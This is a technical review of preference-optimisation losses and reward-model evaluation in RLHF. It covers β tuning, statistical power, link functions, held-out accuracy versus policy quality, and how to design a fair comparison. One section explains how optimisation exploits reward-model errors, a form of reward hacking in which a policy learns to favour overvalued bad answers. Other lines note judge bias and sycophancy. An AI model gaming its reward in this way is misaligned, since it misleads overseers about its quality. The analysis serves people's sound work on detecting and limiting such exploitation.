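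The data don't support so small a figure. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%. That difference has a p-value of 0.013, and it is not significant only because Li divided the usual threshold by 19, the number of comparisons. With five runs per loss and a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs, the test reliably detects only differences of around 7 points or more. The result is therefore consistent with effects of several points in either direction.

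The variation between runs is also suspect. Li found that a software fault had given every run the same order of training data, regardless of random seed, and 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with the same training loss in all five runs. After fixing the fault, Li retrained a few methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2% (standard deviation 0.2) and DPO 49.1% (0.6), a gap much larger than the variation between runs. Because the test has 1,319 problems, each score also has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

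Both methods used β = 0.1, so IPO's lead may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the shape of the loss. At 7 billion parameters, DPO led instead, with 83.9% to IPO's 81.4%.

Using the same setting across methods can make a comparison misleading, as it may have done for SimPO. SimPO came last in the main test, 11.5 points below DPO, which was the only significant difference. Li ran it with β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. To meet that margin, the winner's average log-probability per token must exceed the loser's by 5, so its tokens must be about 148 times as probable on average. Few pairs of fluent answers could satisfy that. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which also uses a length-normalised loss, sets β to 5 for seven of its eight models. Surprisingly, SimPO with Li's settings was the best method at 7 billion parameters, at 85.8%.

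### β and the learning rate

β affects the speed of training as well as its destination. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta t)\,\nabla t,$$

so at the start of training, when $t=0$, halving β halves the step. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that under plain gradient descent this is equivalent to lowering the learning rate. A sweep over β at one learning rate therefore varies both.

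Swapping the loss has the same side effect. At β = 0.1, the gradient of the IPO loss in its usual form, $(t-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, is 200 times as large as DPO's at the first training step. Optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent size, which cancels most of this factor but not changes in the relative weight of different pairs.

A developer also cannot safely copy settings from another project. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO over a dense grid of learning rates and values of β on several sizes of one model family. The best learning rate changed with model size, and the best settings on one dataset did not carry over to another. Any comparison of preference models at fixed default settings has the same problem, because the defaults may not suit the model size or dataset being tested.

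### Data, base models and fresh samples

The table compares some of these differences with the effects of other training choices. The HelpSteer2 result comes from the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier. Percentage points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, so only the rough order of the effects is informative.

| Change | Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic to squared loss, both tuned (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Arena-Hard | 0.1 |
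| DPO to Mallows on the same pairs (Tang and Feng) | AlpacaEval, adjusted | −1.9 |
| β tuned instead of fixed at 1, for ORPO and ASFT (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | AlpacaEval, adjusted | 3.5 and 8.3 |
| Direct comparisons instead of labels derived from ratings (HelpSteer2) | AlpacaEval, adjusted | 7.8 |
| Fixed pairs to online reinforcement learning (Li) | GSM8K | 8.9 |
| Separate supervised stage before ORPO (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | AlpacaEval, adjusted | 9.3 |
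| Gemma-2-9B instead of Mistral-7B, both with DPO (Tang and Feng) | AlpacaEval, adjusted | 34.7 |

Most of the difference between Gemma and Mistral existed before preference training, when they were 32.2 points apart. DPO added 11.3 points to one and 8.8 to the other. A stronger base model mostly provides a better starting point, although Ahrabian and colleagues found that it also produces a better reward model.

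The gains from tuning β are large partly because β = 1 was a poor setting for ASFT and ORPO. On summarisation, tuning it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. Comparing the two losses only at β = 1 would therefore have shown a very large effect of the choice of loss, most of which disappears with tuning.

In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, which has no new experiments, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say the choice between online and offline data is perhaps the most consequential of all. They argue that an online method depends less on the dataset's coverage because it can generate missing answers itself and needs the dataset to cover only what the best policy would say.

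Li's 8.9-point difference supports this, with some caveats. The online method, a version of GRPO, learned from fresh answers, but it also had no KL penalty and used a different training signal. At 0.5 billion parameters it scored slightly below DPO (32.5% to 34.0%) and used 46 times as much computation as the best offline methods. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, which samples no new answers, also beat DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters.

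All of these effects are smaller on tasks other than the training task. Li's five main methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by 0.5 points on a set of harder maths problems and 0.5 points on three general benchmarks.

### Effects on length, diversity and refusals

A change in how a model behaves may not show up in its win rate. The change with the most evidence is in answer length. Tang and Feng's length-adjusted scores and the answer lengths that Zhang and colleagues measured both suggest that replacing Bradley-Terry can make answers longer.

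Differences in answer format can look like large differences in ability. On GSM8K at 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points under a scorer that requires the expected answer format. A more lenient scorer put the two models within a point of each other. It raised the supervised model's score by 3.9 points and lowered SimPO's by 4.9, which can happen because lenient scorers sometimes extract the wrong number.

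None of the four comparisons that swapped losses had diversity, refusals or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a main outcome. Two measured KL divergence from a reference model, which shows how far a policy has moved but not how varied its answers are. Li took only the most probable answer from each model, so that study couldn't have detected a loss of variety.

The lack of refusal data is the most serious gap, because preference models differ most when annotators almost all agree. Such agreement is rare for summaries, maths problems and technical questions, so similar scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that the choice of preference model doesn't matter for safety training. Sycophancy is less likely to depend on the link function, because if annotators consistently prefer flattery, any increasing link function gives the flattering answer the higher reward.

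### Do the results extend to frontier models?

No developer appears to have published a test of this kind on a model as large as the frontier models of 2026. Tang and Feng's largest policy had 9 billion parameters, Li's had 7 billion, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used up to 14 billion in a check on maths problems. The HelpSteer2 experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model, but they compared margins and weights within the logistic loss and did not test alternatives to the logistic curve.

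Extrapolating from the small models is risky. Between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, SimPO rose from last to first among the offline methods, and supervised fine-tuning fell from first to last. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but it made little difference at 3 billion, so it probably didn't cause the reversal. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation, different losses should give similar results when a task is easy for the model. If so, the choice of loss might make almost no difference to a frontier model on ordinary chat benchmarks but still matter on tasks near the limit of its ability.

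## Should the preference model be tuned, and by what measure?

Changing the link function makes little measured difference once developers tune β, but the results vary with model size, dataset and judge. A developer could therefore keep Bradley-Terry, try several preference models and keep the best, or estimate the link function from the data.

### The three positions

There are two arguments for keeping Bradley-Terry, which Lambert treats as the standard choice. The first is that a reward model mainly needs to rank answers correctly. Sun and colleagues make this argument, although they use it to show that a simple classifier could replace Bradley-Terry. The second is that other settings matter more than the preference model. Tang and colleagues, for example, found that β mattered more than the loss. If these arguments are right, developers should spend spare computing time on β, the base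 model or better labels.

Changing the usual training settings can still improve a reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained dozens of Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Combining two datasets gave better average scores than using either alone, whichever base model they used. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained for two passes, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

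Researchers who tune the preference model tend not to argue for tuning as a general policy. The HelpSteer2 team compared three losses on RewardBench, and Zhang et al. used the same benchmark to choose the number of coordinates in their general preference model. Gheshlaghi Azar et al. and Tang et al. both included a function in their objectives that the developer can choose.

A good argument for trying several losses is that developers cannot predict which will work best just from knowing how annotators choose. The simulated annotators of Sun and colleagues followed Bradley-Terry exactly, yet the classifier did better than the Bradley-Terry loss once more than about 10% of labels were wrong. In Li's experiments, the ranking of the losses changed with the size of the language model.

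Kallus would estimate the link function instead. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues make a broader case for this approach in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (2026), warning that methods relying too heavily on Bradley-Terry can give biased or unstable results when its assumptions fail. In statistical terms, the link function is a nuisance component, which a developer must estimate to get a good policy but has no other interest in. Frauen and colleagues recommend methods that limit how much errors in such components affect the final result, as Kallus's OSPO does. One training run could then replace a search over many curves.

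Estimation cannot correct labels that measure the wrong thing. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a language-model judge that favours long answers, with no human labels to check it against. Collecting more of its judgements only makes the biased estimate more precise. A flexible link function would not remove the bias either, because it would fit the judge's preference for length as if it were a preference for quality.

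### What can held-out labels measure?

Tuning requires a score for comparing candidate preference models. The easiest score to compute is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which uses only the order of the rewards. Likelihood also uses the predicted probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Calibration measures whether answers predicted to win 80% of the time actually win that often.

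All three measures can miss differences that change the policy. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the better of two answers to one prompt, and 95% prefer the better of two answers to a second prompt. With suitable reward gaps, each of the four link functions below can match both shares exactly. The starting model gives both answers to each prompt equal probability, and β is set separately for each link function so that the average KL divergence is 0.2.

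| | Linear | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at 95% divided by gap at 60% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 19.4 |
| Expected held-out accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Expected held-out log loss | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Better answer, 60% prompt | 62.0% | 58.7% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
| Better answer, 95% prompt | 90.1% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 91.3% |

The last two rows show how often each policy gives the better answer. Every link function is perfectly calibrated here, yet these rates differ by up to nine percentage points between policies on the prompt on which annotators disagree.

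Likelihood can distinguish the link functions only if comparisons overlap, so that one set of rewards must fit several pairs. Even then the differences may be tiny. In the earlier four-answer example, using Thurstone's model when Bradley-Terry is right raises the average log loss on B and C by only 0.0007 and does not change accuracy.

Calibration alone is an even weaker measure. A model that predicted 77.5% for the better answer to both prompts would be perfectly calibrated overall but would miss the difference between the prompts. Its log loss would be 0.533, so likelihood would reveal the problem. Calibration is still worth checking, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that developers may overlook calibration problems if they look only at benchmark scores.

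Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Its Ties category also tests how far apart the rewards are, using 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model scores better if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. A developer could use this test to compare link functions, but it covers few prompts and doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

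### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-N sampling. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven benchmarks and used each of 113 reward models to select one. Average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. The experiments used 17 reward models to train policies, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good ones. These policies roughly matched a DPO model trained on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. Some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. Lowering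 β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the problem.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found accuracy more useful. Nine reward models each scored the same 128,000 answers, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and used the pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which. Of the measures tested, accuracy on human preferences best predicted the policies' scores, with an overall correlation of 0.77.

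With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The reported figure is also probably too high, because the researchers compared many measures and highlighted the best. The result still fits the best-of-N evidence, because their method used only the order of the rewards, so stretching the gaps between scores would have produced the same DPO dataset.

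Razin and colleagues tested policy gradient training, which also uses the spacing. The table gives each measure's correlation with the increase in gold reward after one pass through the prompts. Off-policy accuracy is measured on existing UltraFeedback answers, and on-policy accuracy on answers from the model about to be trained.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gold-reward gain |
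|---|---|
| Variance of rewards | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies combined | 0.94 |

The correlations cover only six rewards, and the negative one for on-policy accuracy depends on a single artificial case, the perfectly accurate reward with deliberately compressed scores. The other five rank in the same order by on-policy accuracy as by variance, so we can't tell from them which property helped. The result for off-policy accuracy is more worrying for a search, because selecting by accuracy on existing answers would have rejected the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers. That model had the worst off-policy accuracy, 63.0%, but the highest variance and the best on-policy accuracy, 66.0%.

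A reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the starting language model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not the largest increase in gold reward. Tuning a preference model to maximize reward variance may therefore not maximize gold reward.

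Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Chen team that studied sampling, report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions and judged the answers with separate reward models.

| Quality being judged | Accuracy of the training reward models | Accuracy of the model used as judge |
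|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test. A policy could therefore have scored lower for differing from the judge, even if its answers were no worse. Chen and colleagues also varied accuracy partly by training the reward models for different numbers of steps, from 2 to 5,730, which may have changed the spread of the rewards too. They suggest overfitting as an explanation, but don't isolate its effect.

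More recent work also finds that accuracy alone can mislead. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, but a Qwen3-8B policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting ranking mistakes by how much they would harm policy gradient training, because some are harmless or even helpful. The weighted measure usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

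Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling or for ranking answers before DPO. For reinforcement learning, it is better suited to rejecting bad reward models than to choosing among good ones. Most of these studies compared reward models that all used Bradley-Terry, so they show the limits of accuracy but not which preference model works best.

### Optimisation finds what the preference model overvalues

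Held-out data show how a preference model performs on existing answers, but training changes which answers the policy produces. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) explain in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that this makes errors worse because, where labels are missing, optimisation favours the answers that the preference model overvalues, so its errors do not average out.

Suppose the starting model gives one kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 5 points above the other answers. The KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{5/\beta}$. At β = 0.5, the policy gives the bad answer 69% of the time. A held-out set of 10,000 pairs would contain about two such answers, so the scoring error would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy or likelihood on that set.

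The same search for weaknesses can help developers find errors. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on different parts of UltraFeedback, using labels from a language model. They then trained two policies to play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first policy writes an answer meant to keep the preference models in agreement. The second sees that answer and writes another, aimed at making the preference models disagree about which is better.

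Disagreement among the five models helped identify wrong predictions. Their average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of held-out pairs, but on 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement. On new prompts, training raised the share of pairs above a high-disagreement threshold from 10.0% to 33.7%. The share of all pairs that were both above the threshold and predicted wrongly rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

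These policies learned to create or avoid disagreement rather than to earn high rewards, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how ordinary RLHF exploits errors. The preference models' overall error rate on the policies' answers fell from 34.3% before training to 19.4% after. The rate before training was higher than on the held-out pairs, though some of that difference may be due to slightly different labelling procedures or to the new pairs being harder.

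More flexible preference models can leave more errors to exploit. Formenti and colleagues compare two ways to estimate preferences among K answers when each answer has a single true reward. One method estimates every pair separately, while the other estimates each answer's reward from all the comparisons involving it. With equal amounts of data, their upper bound on the largest error is higher for the separate estimates by a factor that grows roughly as √K. That factor is about six for 100 answers at 95% confidence.

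This calculation assumes a linear link function and no shared information between pairs. A general preference model that represents each answer as a vector does share information, so its disadvantage may be smaller. The calculation is still a reason not to choose the most flexible model just because it can represent more preferences. A bounded reward could reduce the damage by limiting how much any answer is overvalued, but held-out accuracy would not measure this benefit.

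### What would a fair test require?

The quality of the trained policy is the most relevant score, but it is expensive to measure. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that it is also noisy and depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy network and the amount of computation. A fair test should hold these constant while changing the preference model:

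1. Train every candidate on the same human comparisons, starting from the same base model. For RLHF with a separate reward model, use the same family of base models for the reward model and the policy.
2. Give every candidate the same tuning budget, including separate searches over β and the learning rate.
3. Repeat the best setting with several random seeds, retraining the reward model each time.
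4. Compare policies at the same KL divergence and also after the same number of training steps.
5. Collect new human judgements of the trained policies' answers, using prompts and a judging procedure that played no part in tuning.

Comparing preference models at equal KL divergence measures something different from comparing them at equal training steps. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence, though some took longer. The test should also include prompts on which nearly everyone agrees, such as those that clearly call for a safety refusal.

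A gold reward model cannot show which preference model best suits human annotators, because the rule that turns its scores into labels may favour one of the models being compared. The final test therefore needs human labels.

The table gives estimated costs for two versions of such a test. The larger version uses a grid of six values of β and four learning rates, the minimum used by Gorbatovski and colleagues. The smaller version tests six values of β at one learning rate.

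| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference models compared | 2 | 4 |
| Tuning runs | 12 | 96 |
| Final runs, six seeds each | 12 | 24 |
| Total policy runs | 24 | 120 |
| Reward models to train, if separate | 12 | 24 |

Repeating either test on a second base model would double the resources it needs. The small version also uses one learning rate for both candidates, which might not suit both.

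Six seeds are enough to detect only fairly large effects. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, six runs per method would detect a true difference of 2 points at least 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, as in Li's main experiment, detecting the same difference that often would take about 17 runs per method. Detecting the 0.1-point difference that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured between DPO and IPO on Arena-Hard would take roughly 1,600 runs per method, even with the smaller standard deviation. No ordinary search could reliably find an effect that small, and it wouldn't matter in most applications.

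A developer can save compute by rejecting candidates with poor held-out likelihood and training policies only with the rest. The held-out set should include fresh answers from the starting policy and from early training runs. Human annotators could judge two samples, a random one to estimate the overall error rate and one chosen for high disagreement among preference models. In the data from Formenti and colleagues, the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement had about 1.7 times as many errors per label as the full set.

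### How can a search overfit to the judge?

A preference model can look better than another just because more settings were tried for it. Suppose 24 settings produce equally good policies, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will be about 2.5 points too high on average. With six settings, it will be about 1.6 points too high. A new method tuned over 24 settings would therefore appear to beat an equally good Bradley-Terry baseline tuned over six by nearly a point. Judging every policy on the same prompts reduces this effect by making the errors less independent, and a fresh evaluation of the selected policies removes it.

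Testing on new prompts does not remove a systematic bias in the judge. If a language-model judge rewards length, a search can select the preference model that leads to the longest answers, and repeating the test with the same judge will favor that model again. Adjusting for length addresses only that bias. A second language-model judge may share the first one's biases, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that even human approval has this problem when it is used for both training and testing. Where possible, the final evaluation should also check facts, code or safety requirements directly.

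Human evaluation at this scale is feasible but slow to detect small differences. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes in six days across 13 language models, an average of 190 for each pair. Their nine trained policies had Arena scores from 1,172 to 1,216, which implies a 56% win rate for the best against the worst. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split by two standard errors would take about 2,500 votes on one pair of policies. The votes should also cover several training seeds, because votes on one policy from each method would mostly show which of those two runs turned out better.
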